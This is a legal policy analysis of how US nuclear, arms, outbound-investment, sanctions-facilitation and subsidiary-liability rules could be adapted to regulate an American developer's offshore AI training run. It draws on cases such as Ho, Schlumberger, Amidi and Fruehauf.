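From 1997 until April 2016, Ho helped China General Nuclear obtain American expertise without authorization, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to Serve Twenty-Four Months in Federal Prison* (2017). He found experts in the US civil nuclear industry and signed contracts with them, and he and the company arranged their travel to China and paid them. The company wanted to design and build reactor components faster and more cheaply. The advice covered small reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors inside the reactor core, and the checking of reactor computer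 codes.

Prosecutors alleged that in 2009 Ho told potential recruits that "China has the budget to spend" and that it wanted to design its own nuclear instruments, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. One recruit, Ching Ning Guey, was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, King's College London recounts. Guey reached a plea deal in 2015 and helped the government build its case. The two men were the first people ever charged under this part of the 1954 Act, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reported.

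The indictment alleged that Ho meant to secure an advantage for China, which exposed him to a life sentence. It also accused him of conspiring to act as an unregistered Chinese agent. In January 2017 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization, which carried up to ten years in prison. The government agreed to drop the remaining counts. In August a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine.

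The case proves that the United States can punish someone for supplying people and advice to a foreign project without having to show that he exported any equipment. It is a weaker test of the law's reach abroad, because the Justice Department described the recruits as based in the United States, and Ho had a home and a company there. The Chinese company has been harder to pursue. In September 2023, more than seven years after the indictment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee was still dealing with a government request to order the company to show cause, a step toward holding it in contempt (*United States v. China Gen. Nuclear Power Co*, 2023).

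The dates also suggest that detection was slow, since Ho's activities went on for almost 19 years before prosecutors charged him. An AI developer could finish dozens of training runs in that time.

### Defense services under the arms-traffic rules

The State Department licenses a similar kind of help under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military equipment and technology. An American provides a "defense service" if she helps a foreign person design, make, repair or use a listed military item, or trains foreign forces. She needs the State Department's approval whether she works in the United States or abroad.

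The arms rules are stricter than Part 810 about public information. An American needs approval to provide a defense service even if she uses only public-domain information, because the license covers her help rather than the information. An AI rule might need the same feature, since a skilled team can do a great deal with published training methods.

Prosecutors have also applied the State Department's arms rules to Americans who worked on software for a foreign employer. In September 2021, three former members of the US military or intelligence agencies agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over their work as managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked computers for the benefit of the Emirati government. Prosecutors treated the men's work as an unlicensed defense service. Their case is more like an offshore training run than Ho's is, because the work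 took place abroad and consisted largely of writing and running code. But the arms rules applied because the work was military or intelligence in character. An ordinary commercial language model is not on the list of military items, so most offshore training would fall outside the rules.

### Applying the nuclear model to AI training

Congress could copy much of Part 810 by replacing special nuclear material with AI models above a compute threshold. In the example run, the Delaware developer would be responsible for its subsidiary. The rule would directly bind the 22 US citizens among the engineers, the six managers in California, and probably the three permanent residents. It would not directly bind the other 15 engineers while they are abroad, but the developer would have to check their nationalities before sharing controlled technology with them, because Part 810 takes an employee's citizenship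 into account even when he works for a US company's foreign subsidiary. The rule would probably not cover the data center's local owner, since a tenant does not normally control its landlord.

If the host country were on an approved list, the developer would only have to report the run within 30 days of starting it. By that deadline, about a quarter of the computation would be complete. A government that wanted tests between stages would therefore have to treat large runs like uranium enrichment, which requires permission whatever the host country. The caseload might be manageable, since the Energy Department received only 30 applications in fiscal 2020 and few developers can afford a run of 10^27 operations.

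International inspections also support the nuclear system. IAEA inspectors can measure and track uranium and plutonium because they are physical materials. A finished AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and no international body has the right to enter a data center and check what is being trained there.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to a controlled material. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page lists an interim rule of November 16, 2026, meant to close the remote-access gap in the chip controls. It does not cover what an American developer does with chips it may lawfully use.

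Nuclear suppliers are also few, and most of their governments follow common guidelines through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a buyer denied enrichment technology by the United States has few other places to get it. But the American industry told GAO that it had lost business to competitors from Russia, Japan, South Korea and France because US licensing was slower. The US share of nuclear exports did fall between 1994 and 2008, though licensing may explain only part of the decline, since some of those competitors also had subsidies or state owners.

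AI training has no such group of suppliers with common rules. A foreign company can use published methods and hire engineers from many countries, most of whom would not be bound by a US licensing requirement. The effect of the nuclear model beyond American developers would depend on whether other governments adopted similar rules.

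## The US outbound investment rule and its AI thresholds

Since January 2, 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, based partly on how much computing they use to train their models. Unlike the export and nuclear rules, the regulation (31 CFR Part 850) has numerical thresholds for AI training. It also makes American parent companies responsible for certain deals by their foreign subsidiaries. A law on offshore training could use both features, though Part 850 covers investment in other companies' models, not a US developer's own training.

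### From emergency order to regulation

President Biden created the program with Executive Order 14105 of August 9, 2023. He declared a national emergency over China's development of technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses, and named three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum technologies, and AI. Treasury took public comments on two drafts before publishing the final rule in November 2024.

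The government was worried about what American investors bring to companies besides money. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains that they also bring management help, access to talent, and a reputation that attracts other investors. Export controls on chips do not stop an experienced investor from helping a Chinese start-up recruit engineers or find customers.

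The order relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions. Presidents can use that law against threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and Biden formally found that the threat his order addressed did. To regulate offshore training under the same law, a president would have to make a similar finding about a model that an American company had designed and controlled, which would be harder to defend.

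### Which investments count

The rule binds US persons, in the usual broad sense, when they make deals with companies from mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau that work in the listed technologies. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business there, is organized under Chinese law, or is at least half owned by Chinese persons. Some holding companies elsewhere also count if such businesses account for most of their revenue, profit or spending.

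The rule covers share purchases, loans that carry a share of profits or a board seat, conversions of debt into shares, joint ventures, new operations in China, and some investments in foreign funds. It exempts ordinary loans, most purchases of publicly traded shares, and deals that investors had committed to before the rule took effect.

Part 850 restricts Americans' investments but not their labor, and it also lets them accept shares in a Chinese company as part of their pay. An American researcher could therefore join a Chinese AI developer and receive stock options without telling Treasury, although the export rules might apply if she knew the model was for military intelligence.

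### The AI tests

Treasury sorts covered deals into two tiers. It bans some, and requires investors to report others. The text of the regulation, U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), has tests based on the intended use of an AI system and tests based on the computing operations used to train it:

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that | Treatment |
|---|---|
| took more than 10^25 operations to train | Ban |
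| took more than 10^24 operations to train, using mainly biological sequence data (such as DNA) | Ban |
| is designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Ban |
| is designed for one of those uses but falls outside the ban | Notification |
| the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notification |
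| took more than 10^23 operations to train | Notification |

A system is covered if it meets any one test, and if it meets tests in both tiers, the deal is banned. A deal that would otherwise require only notification is also banned if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or one of several other government lists.

The tests apply to the company, regardless of what the investment would fund. An American could not buy shares in a private Chinese company to fund its shopping app if the company had also trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 operations. The location of the computers does not matter either, so a Chinese developer that trains in a rented Malaysian data center is subject to the same tests as one that trains in Shanghai.

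The regulation counts both integer and floating-point operations but has no method for adding them up. It does not specify whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one, or whether failed experiments and later fine-tuning belong in the total. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can count as developing it, but a company that only adapts one for its own internal, non-commercial use generally does not.

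### Duties before and after a deal

An investor must first find out what the Chinese company does. As under the export rules, an investor counts as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable. Treasury can also find that an investor had reason to know a fact simply because it failed to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal.

To judge that inquiry, Treasury looks at the questions the investor asked, the written guarantees it sought from the company, and its use of public records and commercial databases. It also considers whether the investor ignored warning signs, such as evasive answers. For an AI company, the investor would need to ask how many operations were used to train each model, and perhaps check the answer against the number of chips and the length of the training run.

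If the deal is legal but notifiable, the investor must file a report within 30 calendar days of completion. The report covers the price, the commercial reason for the deal, the investor's shares and board seats, the company's technology and known customers, and who owns the investor and the company. The chief executive or another authorized person must certify it, and knowingly making a false statement is a crime. Investors must keep the report and supporting documents, including pitch decks and research on the company, for ten years.

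Notification gives the government information about an investment but not a veto, and Treasury may respond with only an electronic receipt. Investors who want to make a banned investment must ask for a national interest exemption, to which Treasury can attach binding conditions.

If an investor learns only afterwards that a deal was notifiable or banned, it must report the deal within 30 days of learning this. Reporting does not protect the investor if Treasury concludes that it should have known earlier.

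The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a banned stake.

### A worked example

Suppose a California venture capital firm wants to pay $20 million for shares in a private company in Hangzhou that develops a general-purpose chatbot. The company trained its largest model on 2,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, for 2 million seconds (about 23 days). The training run used 4 × 10^24 operations, which is 40 times the notification threshold but less than half of the general threshold for a ban. If the deal closed on March 3, 2026, the firm would have to file a notification by April 2.

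If the company had trained a model of the same size mainly on DNA and protein sequences, the investment would be illegal, because the threshold for biological data is 10^24 operations. It would also be illegal if the company were on the Entity List, even with the original model and price.

Suppose the company later trains a new chatbot on the same chips for 70 days. The run takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the general threshold for a ban. The firm can keep its existing shares, because the rule depends on what it knew when it bought them, but it can't buy more. If part of its original $20 million was a loan convertible into shares, it can't convert the loan either, because Treasury treats the conversion as a separate deal. Buying another $10 million of shares could bring a civil fine of up to $20 million.

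The case is harder if the firm invests while the larger run is still only planned. The rule defines development to include design work, and knowledge to include awareness that something will probably happen, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against investing. But the threshold refers to a system that "is trained" with a given amount of computing, so the firm could argue that an unfinished model does not yet count.

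### Responsibility for foreign subsidiaries

The California firm could not escape the rule by having a Singapore subsidiary buy the shares. Part 850 applies to every "controlled foreign entity", meaning an entity organized abroad in which a US person holds more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power. The term also covers foreign partnerships and funds that a US person runs as general partner or investment adviser. If the subsidiary makes a notifiable investment, the US parent must report it. If the investment would be illegal for a US person, the parent must take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" it.

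Treasury judges those steps by considering whether the parent had a compliance agreement with the subsidiary, used its shareholder rights, trained staff, kept documented internal controls, and tested or audited them. As under the nuclear rules, the duty falls on the parent, not the foreign company.

Treasury's first penalty under the rule concerned a foreign subsidiary. On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, did not report the deal. Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the penalty that October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*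 (2026).

Treasury found the deal through routine compliance work and market monitoring, according to *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026). The case shows that the United States can punish a parent company at home over a small investment that its foreign subsidiary made entirely within China. But the violation was a missing report, which is easy to prove, and the case does not show how Treasury would treat a parent that tried to stop its subsidiary and failed.

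Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the rule's first 21 months, or about five a month, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. The number does not measure how many investors failed to report or how many deals the ban prevented.

### The COINS Act and the proposed new rule

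On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defense bill. The act gave the program express authority from Congress, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), so the program no longer depends on an emergency order. The act also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered sectors and let Treasury add others. It extended the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro's government remained in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Investors will be able to ask Treasury for confidential advice on whether a planned deal is covered.

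The act left most of the details to Treasury, and another law firm, Skadden, did not expect it to have a major effect on investment flows. The rule that Treasury proposed on October 22, 2026, would go much further by dropping the compute thresholds and banning investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal calls these "super intelligence systems", but in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group interprets the definition as including robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and any software that runs on an AI model.

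Under this proposal, the $20 million investment in Hangzhou would be illegal no matter how little computing the company had used. The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). Amidi's $92,478 investment would still exceed that threshold.

Treasury also wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by moving their registration abroad. In 2025 it examined an investment by the American firm Benchmark Capital in the Chinese start-up Manus, which had moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group reports that Treasury struggled to justify the review. The proposed rule would also cover companies under the "control or direction" of Chinese persons, whoever owns the shares, and companies whose main business activities are in China. Americans who are executives at foreign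 companies would have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly use their authority to bring about.

Treasury is accepting comments until December 7, 2026, and must issue the final rule by March 13, 2027. Part 850 and its thresholds remain in force until then. The new rule would not apply to earlier deals, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

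### What a training rule could borrow

Thresholds would be easier to apply to developers than to investors. An investor has to rely on what a Chinese company tells it, but a developer plans its own training runs and has the records. Treasury's thresholds are too low for a training law, however. On the 100,000 chips in the example run, a model would pass 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^25 in about 28 hours. The law would also need to define how to count operations, or a developer could stay below the threshold by treating several stages of one project as separate runs.

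Treasury's proposal to drop its compute thresholds after less than two years is a warning for lawmakers considering similar ones. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which made a single number a poor way to identify advanced models. But Treasury's aim is to deny money to Chinese developers, which doesn't require separating large models from small ones. Testing every American model would burden university laboratories and small start-ups, so a testing duty would need some dividing line, even if compute proves to be the wrong one.

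The two tiers would also suit training. Congress could require developers to report moderately large runs and get permission for the largest. The reporting deadline would have to change, because Treasury allows 30 days after a deal is completed. With the same deadline, a developer could report a training run after the model was finished, too late to require a test between stages.

The parent's duty is probably the most useful part of Part 850. In the example run, it would make the Delaware developer responsible for its wholly owned subsidiary, including the work of the 15 engineers who are not US persons. The developer could audit the subsidiary's logs, require it to pass safety tests before each stage, and cut off its money or code if it refused. Many records of those steps would be at the California headquarters, within reach of US investigators.

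The duty would be harder to enforce for training than for investments, because a skipped safety test leaves less evidence than a purchase of shares. Congress could penalize a parent company that lacked proper controls, even if nobody could prove that its subsidiary had skipped a test.

Because Part 850 sets the threshold at more than half of the votes, a developer could also usually avoid the duty by putting its training into an equally owned joint venture with a foreign partner. The Energy Department's nuclear rules instead judge control from the facts of each activity, a test that would be harder to evade but less predictable for companies.

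A law on offshore AI training would need to treat two of Part 850's exceptions differently. The rule exempts money that a US parent sends to its foreign subsidiary if the money supports work outside the listed technologies, or maintains listed work that the subsidiary was doing before January 2, 2025. An American company could therefore keep funding AI research that its Beijing office began in 2024. A similar exception in a training law would let developers continue unregulated training at any foreign site they had set up before the law took effect.

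The other exception lets Treasury exempt certain deals involving countries whose own laws address the same security risks. It would be worth adapting for a training law, which could exempt runs in countries that require equivalent tests. That would spare developers duplicate reviews and give host governments a reason to adopt such tests.

As written, Part 850 doesn't apply to the example run, because no Chinese company receives an investment. The rule would affect the developer if it set up a subsidiary in Shanghai to train the same model, because the ban covers new operations in China as well as share purchases. Treasury can therefore already stop an American developer from starting a very large training program through a company in China. The same developer can train a model of any size in a friendly country without telling Treasury.

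## Bans on directing or facilitating work done by others

A company could get around a person-based control by giving the restricted work to foreigners. In the example run, the 15 engineers who are not US persons could do any work that American law forbade the other 25 to do, and they could do it as employees of the subsidiary, which is not a US person either.

US law restricts Americans' involvement in foreigners' deals that Americans could not legally make themselves. Sanctions law forbids them to facilitate such a deal, which covers many kinds of help by staff of any rank. The outbound investment rule forbids them to "knowingly direct" one, which covers only decisions by people with senior authority.

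### Facilitation in sanctions law

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions, and its Iran rules contain a broad facilitation ban. Under section 560.208 of the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), no US person, wherever located, may "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreign person's transaction that would be illegal for an American. For example, if an Indian company sells Indian-made trucks to Iran, an American in its Mumbai credit department may not approve the financing, but her Indian colleague may.

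Section 560.417 gives three examples of facilitation. A US company may not change its procedures so that a foreign affiliate can accept a particular Iranian contract without the US company's approval, if that approval was previously required. It may not change an affiliate's procedures for the specific purpose of enabling prohibited deals. It also may not refer an order or request for bids to a foreign person or company if it could not accept the business itself.

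The ban on changing procedures stops a company from removing Americans from the chain of approval. If a Texas head office normally signs off on contracts above $1 million, it can't waive that requirement to let its Dubai affiliate take a $3 million Iranian order. According to *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.417*, a commentary on the rule, the text suggests that the change could be a violation even if no deal followed.

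Such bans are common. *OFAC Note Implicit "Facilitation" Prohibitions* found explicit ones in every embargo active in April 2024 that was based on emergency economic powers, although the bans for North Korea and Syria appeared narrower than the one for Iran.

The closest precedent for an offshore training run is the Schlumberger case. In March 2015 a subsidiary of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the sanctions on Iran and Sudan and to pay about $232.7 million. Foreign affiliates did the drilling work in both countries, but managers at a business unit in Texas approved their spending on equipment, made business decisions about the two countries and helped fix broken tools remotely. In some requests, staff abroad disguised Iran as "Northern Gulf" and Sudan as "Southern Egypt".

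A manager's approval of a contract can be enough to breach a ban. In 2021 the Houston equipment maker Cameron International agreed to pay about $1.4 million because American senior managers had approved contracts for its Romanian subsidiary to supply a Russian oil project in the Arctic. OFAC treated the approvals as a service, and services to such projects were banned.

### Knowingly directing a foreign company

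The outbound investment rule has a narrower ban, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction* (2024). US persons may not knowingly direct a foreign company's deal that they know would be illegal for a US person. The ban applies only if they have authority, alone or as part of a group, to make or substantially participate in the company's decisions, and use it "to direct, order, decide upon, or approve" the deal. Officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities have this authority.

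Treasury was worried about cases such as an American senior manager at a foreign fund who steers its money into a Chinese AI company. In explaining the final rule, Treasury said it had dropped "senior advisor" from the list of covered positions after a commenter pointed out that advisers do not usually have authority to exercise. It kept group decisions covered because committees make many investment decisions and an exception would be easy to exploit. Approving an annual budget, staffing or procurement is unlikely to be covered, but approving a company's expansion into a restricted business could be.

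According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an American officer of a foreign company violates the ban if she sits on its investment committee and votes for a purchase that she knows would be illegal for an American to make. An American accountant who checks the target's finances on management's instructions does not violate it, because he has no authority to make decisions for the company.

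Only the American is liable under this ban. A senior Treasury official confirmed that her foreign employer is not, according to *Understanding the U.S.'s New Outbound Investment Rules* (Racco and Ghazal, 2025).

### How recusal removes liability

An American executive can avoid liability by recusal, which means formally stepping out of the decision. Under the outbound rule she must stay out of three activities:

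- the formal approval process, including making recommendations;
- reviewing, editing, commenting on, approving or signing the deal documents;
- negotiating with the company receiving the investment or another party to the deal.

She must avoid all three, so she loses the protection if she abstains from the vote but has already marked up the contract. Recusal protects only her, and does not make the deal legal for any other American or excuse a US parent company from its own duties. After the deal closes, she may help manage the investment, because the ban covers only the decision to make it.

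This last limit would be a serious flaw in a law on AI training. If the law treated the start of a training run as the regulated transaction, Americans could recuse themselves from the decision to start it and then manage everything afterwards. To prevent this, Congress would have to treat each stage of the run as a separate decision.

The sanctions rules treat an American's withdrawal from a deal differently. An executive can decline to take part if existing procedures let others decide without her. But if the deal needs her company's approval, the company can't waive that requirement just for that deal, because the waiver would itself be facilitation.

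### The COINS Act's version

The COINS Act, which Treasury is now implementing, extends the ban. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), also covers knowingly directing deals that only require notification. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) presumes that an American who directed such a deal would have to report it to Treasury. The law firm also notes that the act exempts directing passive investments in foreign funds.

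The act has no recusal exception, so Treasury would have to provide one in its regulations. The act also puts the burden of proof on Treasury in enforcement cases, so records of who attended a meeting or commented on a document would be important. Its provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

### Staffing the example run with foreigners

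Neither ban applies to the example run, which involves no sanctioned country or Chinese company, but Congress could copy either one into a law on AI training.

Suppose the law forbids US persons from carrying out a training stage until the model has passed certain safety tests. The developer skips the tests and gives the next stage to the 15 foreign engineers. They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, while the Americans move to other work. The table shows which acts each ban would probably cover.

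| Act | Facilitation | Knowingly directing |
|---|---|---|
| A California manager approves the checkpoint for further training | Yes | Yes, if she has executive responsibilities at the subsidiary |
| An American engineer reviews the foreign team's code remotely | Yes | No, unless he has executive authority and uses it to approve the stage |
| A US recruiter hires foreigners specifically for the untested stage | Probably | No |
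| Head office stops requiring its own approval for the stage | Yes | Unclear |
| Head office provides the software that runs the training job | Yes | No |
| A US payroll clerk pays the subsidiary's staff as usual | Unclear | No |

A facilitation ban would most clearly cover the California manager, because approval is one of the acts it prohibits. Under a ban on directing, her lawyers could argue that she works only for the Delaware parent and holds no position at the subsidiary. The government could reply that anyone who decides when the subsidiary may continue has executive responsibilities there, whatever their title. Congress could avoid this argument by also making the parent responsible for the subsidiary's conduct, as the outbound rule does.

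The two bans would treat the remote reviewer differently. Under a facilitation ban, his work resembles the technical help that Schlumberger's Texas staff gave to drilling crews in Iran. Under a directing ban, he is closer to the accountant in Treasury's example. If he had no authority, he could find every serious bug in the code without violating the directing ban, even if the run would have failed without him.

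A recruiter's liability would depend on her purpose. If she fills ordinary vacancies at the subsidiary, her work has no particular connection to the untested stage. If she is told to replace Americans who can't legally work on that stage, she is helping the developer evade the law. Under the directing ban, though, she would probably not be liable, because she has no executive authority and Treasury regards even approving staffing as routine.

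### Where ordinary services become facilitation

Shared computing systems are the hardest case because multinational companies use them for nearly everything. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United States temporarily let foreign subsidiaries of American companies do business there. A general license that OFAC issued in January 2016 allowed the parent companies to change their procedures and to give those subsidiaries access to automated, company-wide systems for email, accounting and other business support. The license, which OFAC withdrew in 2018, suggests that the facilitation ban could otherwise have applied to a parent company for sharing its email system with a subsidiary.

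Other rules set different limits. OFAC's former Sudan sanctions did not treat purely clerical or reporting work as facilitation, so an American could report on the results of a subsidiary's trade with Sudan but could not finance or insure it. The COINS Act excludes bank lending, payment processing, debt ratings, and contracts secondary to a covered deal, unless those contracts transfer technology or technical knowledge.

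A training law could combine these approaches by exempting general services, such as payroll and email, and covering services that contribute directly to the restricted stage. These would include software that schedules the chips, access to the training code, and an AI coding assistant hosted in California. The developer could comply by cutting off the foreign team's access, and its access logs would give US investigators evidence without a visit to the data center.

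The law would also need to exempt safety work. Under a broad facilitation ban, company lawyers might tell the California managers not to read the subsidiary's reports or ask about the run. That could suit an embargo, but it would be bad for a safety law because the people best able to notice a problem would have a legal reason not to look for one. Americans should be free to receive reports, test the model, and help stop or secure the run.

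### Whether recusal is only paperwork

Recusal may be only a minor inconvenience to an investment fund. An American partner sits out the decision, her foreign colleagues vote to invest, and she can go back to managing the investment once the deal closes. The government gains only a record that she did not take part.

Training a model is different because it depends on continuous expert judgment. Over the 116 days of the example run, the staff have to deal with hardware failures and unexpected results, and decide whether to change course. If the six managers and 25 US-person engineers all had to withdraw, the run would lose 31 of its 46 people, including everyone who approves the stages. The remaining 15 might not be able to finish, or might waste weeks of expensive computing on mistakes that their colleagues would have caught.

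That loss would be substantial only if the ban covered ordinary engineers. If it covered only directing work, the managers would have to withdraw, but the reviewer could keep advising the foreign team. The loss would also shrink over time, because the developer could hire senior foreign staff and have Americans write the code and instructions during earlier, lawful stages. The 2022 withdrawals from Chinese chip plants don't establish how large the loss would be.

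Even a recusal that sets back a foreign project could defeat the purpose of a safety law. An embargo succeeds when skilled Americans leave, because the project becomes harder without them, but under a testing duty their departure would leave an untested model with people whom US law can't easily reach. A manager who controls the run should therefore have to order the tests or stop the stage, and should not be able to avoid that duty by recusing themselves.

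Recusal makes more sense for an American who works for a foreign company that no US person controls. She may be unable to stop its training run, and if she couldn't recuse herself she might have to resign. Treasury kept the option partly so that Americans could continue to hold executive jobs at foreign companies. A training law could also allow recusal, but require a senior American who recuses herself to notify the US government. Officials would learn from the notice that an untested run was probably under way, though giving it could expose her to retaliation from her employer or break local secrecy laws.

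Joint ventures fall between these cases, because a duty on majority owners would not cover a developer that owned only half. The venture's American chief scientist could recuse herself while the foreign partner's staff continued without the tests. To prevent this, Congress could deny recusal to anyone whose employer supplies the model's code, chips or money, even if that employer is not a majority owner.

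## Foreign subsidiaries and laws that block foreign orders

The bans on facilitation and directing restrict Americans involved in a foreign company's deal but leave the company free to make it. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran also prohibit the company from making the deal if Americans own or control it. In the example run, a similar law would bar the subsidiary from starting an untested stage, whether American or foreign engineers did the work. Other governments have resisted such laws for decades, and some have made it illegal for companies in their territory to obey them.

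### How the Cuba and Iran rules bind subsidiaries

The Cuba rules apply to every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) extends this term to companies "wherever organized or doing business" that US citizens, residents or companies own or control. A Colombian company with an American owner therefore has the same duties under these rules as a company in Ohio. The definition does not set an ownership percentage or explain what counts as control.

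Foreign subsidiaries are not US persons under the Iran rules, and until 2012 they could generally sell their own goods to Iran if no American took part. Congress ended this with a provision now in the U.S. Code as *Liability of parent companies for violations of sanctions by foreign subsidiaries*, which section 560.215 of the Iran rules implements. According to *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, Iran is the only sanctions program based on the main emergency-powers law that applies most of its prohibitions to American-owned or American-controlled foreign companies.

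As the eCFR sets out, a US person owns or controls a foreign company under section 560.215 if any one of these is true:

- it holds at least 50 percent of the shares, by vote or value;
- it holds a majority of the board seats;
- it otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

The company violates the rule only if it deals with Iran knowingly, but having reason to know is enough.

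This test covers more companies than the outbound investment rule, which requires more than half of the votes. The difference would matter to a developer that trained its model through a joint venture:

| The developer's link to the foreign company | Outbound investment rule | Iran test |
|---|---|---|
| Owns all of it | Covered | Covered |
| Owns exactly half, with half of the board | Not covered | Covered |
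| Owns 30 percent but chooses the managers and sets policy | Not covered | Covered |
| Only rents computers from it | Not covered | Not covered |

The US parent pays the penalty for the subsidiary's violation, even if it took no part. Mondaq's *OFAC amends ITSR to implement ITRA and Executive Order 13622* notes that this automatic liability is civil, not criminal, and that the rules set no penalty for the subsidiary under section 560.215. The maximum is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A training run may involve no sale, so Congress would need to base the maximum on something else. If it used computing cost, twice the example run's estimated $557 million would be about $1.1 billion.

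### Three parents that paid

In 2012 the general manager of Iscar Turkey, a cutting-tool company that Berkshire Hathaway owned indirectly, began selling to Iran because he expected sanctions to end and wanted an early position in the market. By January 2016 the company had filled 144 orders worth $383,443 through Turkish distributors. According to OFAC (2020), its staff used private email addresses, made up customer names, and gave Berkshire false evidence of a compliance training session. Berkshire had repeatedly told the company that the sanctions applied to it.

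Berkshire learned of the sales from an anonymous tip, reported them and agreed to pay $4,144,651, nearly 11 times their value. The maximum penalty was about $36.8 million. Under the outbound rule, by contrast, a parent can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the deal. If a training law imposed liability as the Iran rule does, a subsidiary's false assurances would not excuse the developer, so the developer would have more reason to check the subsidiary's logs itself.

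The duty can begin on the day a US company buys a foreign one. Key Holding, a Delaware logistics company, bought a Colombian freight business in December 2021. Over the next 19 months, the business arranged 36 shipments to Cuba worth about $3.1 million, most of them food. According to OFAC (2025), its managers did not know that US rules now applied to them, and Key Holding did not know about the shipments. Key Holding paid $608,825. An AI developer that bought a foreign laboratory during a training run could become responsible for a violation in the same way.

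Rice Lake, a Wisconsin maker of scales, did warn its Italian subsidiary, by an email in English, when the United States withdrew permission for such sales to Iran in 2018. The Italian staff stopped direct sales but kept supplying Iran through a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. OFAC (2026) settled the case for $60,764, half the value of the eight orders involved, and criticized the company for not explaining the ban or checking compliance.

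In all three cases the parent reported the violations itself, after a tip or while preparing to sell the business. The cases show that some parents will come forward, but not how often subsidiaries' violations go undetected. The US government offers rewards for information about sanctions violations that leads to penalties above $1 million, and people abroad can qualify. A similar program for AI training could encourage reports from the 15 foreign engineers in the example run, who would have no duty to the United States to report.

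### Fruehauf and the French administrator

In 1965, France showed how a host country can remove a subsidiary from its American parent's control. The truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France, a mostly American-owned French company, and planned to export them to China. US authorities began investigating the deal under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which is also a legal basis for the Cuban embargo. Fruehauf's international arm told the subsidiary to end the contract.

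Berliet refused to release the subsidiary and threatened to sue. The French directors, a minority on the board, sued the American directors in the local commercial court. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the court found that Berliet accounted for 40 percent of the subsidiary's exports, that cancellation could cost more than five million francs in damages, and that more than 600 French workers might lose their jobs. The American side argued that a court had no right to override the majority owners. The court still ordered the subsidiary to complete the contract.

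The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company. It reasoned that judges should protect a company's interests, even against its majority shareholders. The US Treasury then took no action against Fruehauf because it considered that the American parent had lost control.

A host court could do the same to the subsidiary in the example run. The administrator would have the data center lease, the local staff and the latest checkpoint, and the Delaware developer could truthfully tell US officials that it no longer gave the orders. The French case involved a one-time export of trailers, but an administrator with a checkpoint could keep training the model. A US law could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to keep the code and the keys to encrypted checkpoints in the United States, so that it would still control the model if it lost control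 of the subsidiary.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

The largest conflict over subsidiaries began with a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the ban kept General Electric from exporting patented rotors for compressors that European companies were building. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to goods made abroad by subsidiaries of American companies and by foreign companies using American technology under license.

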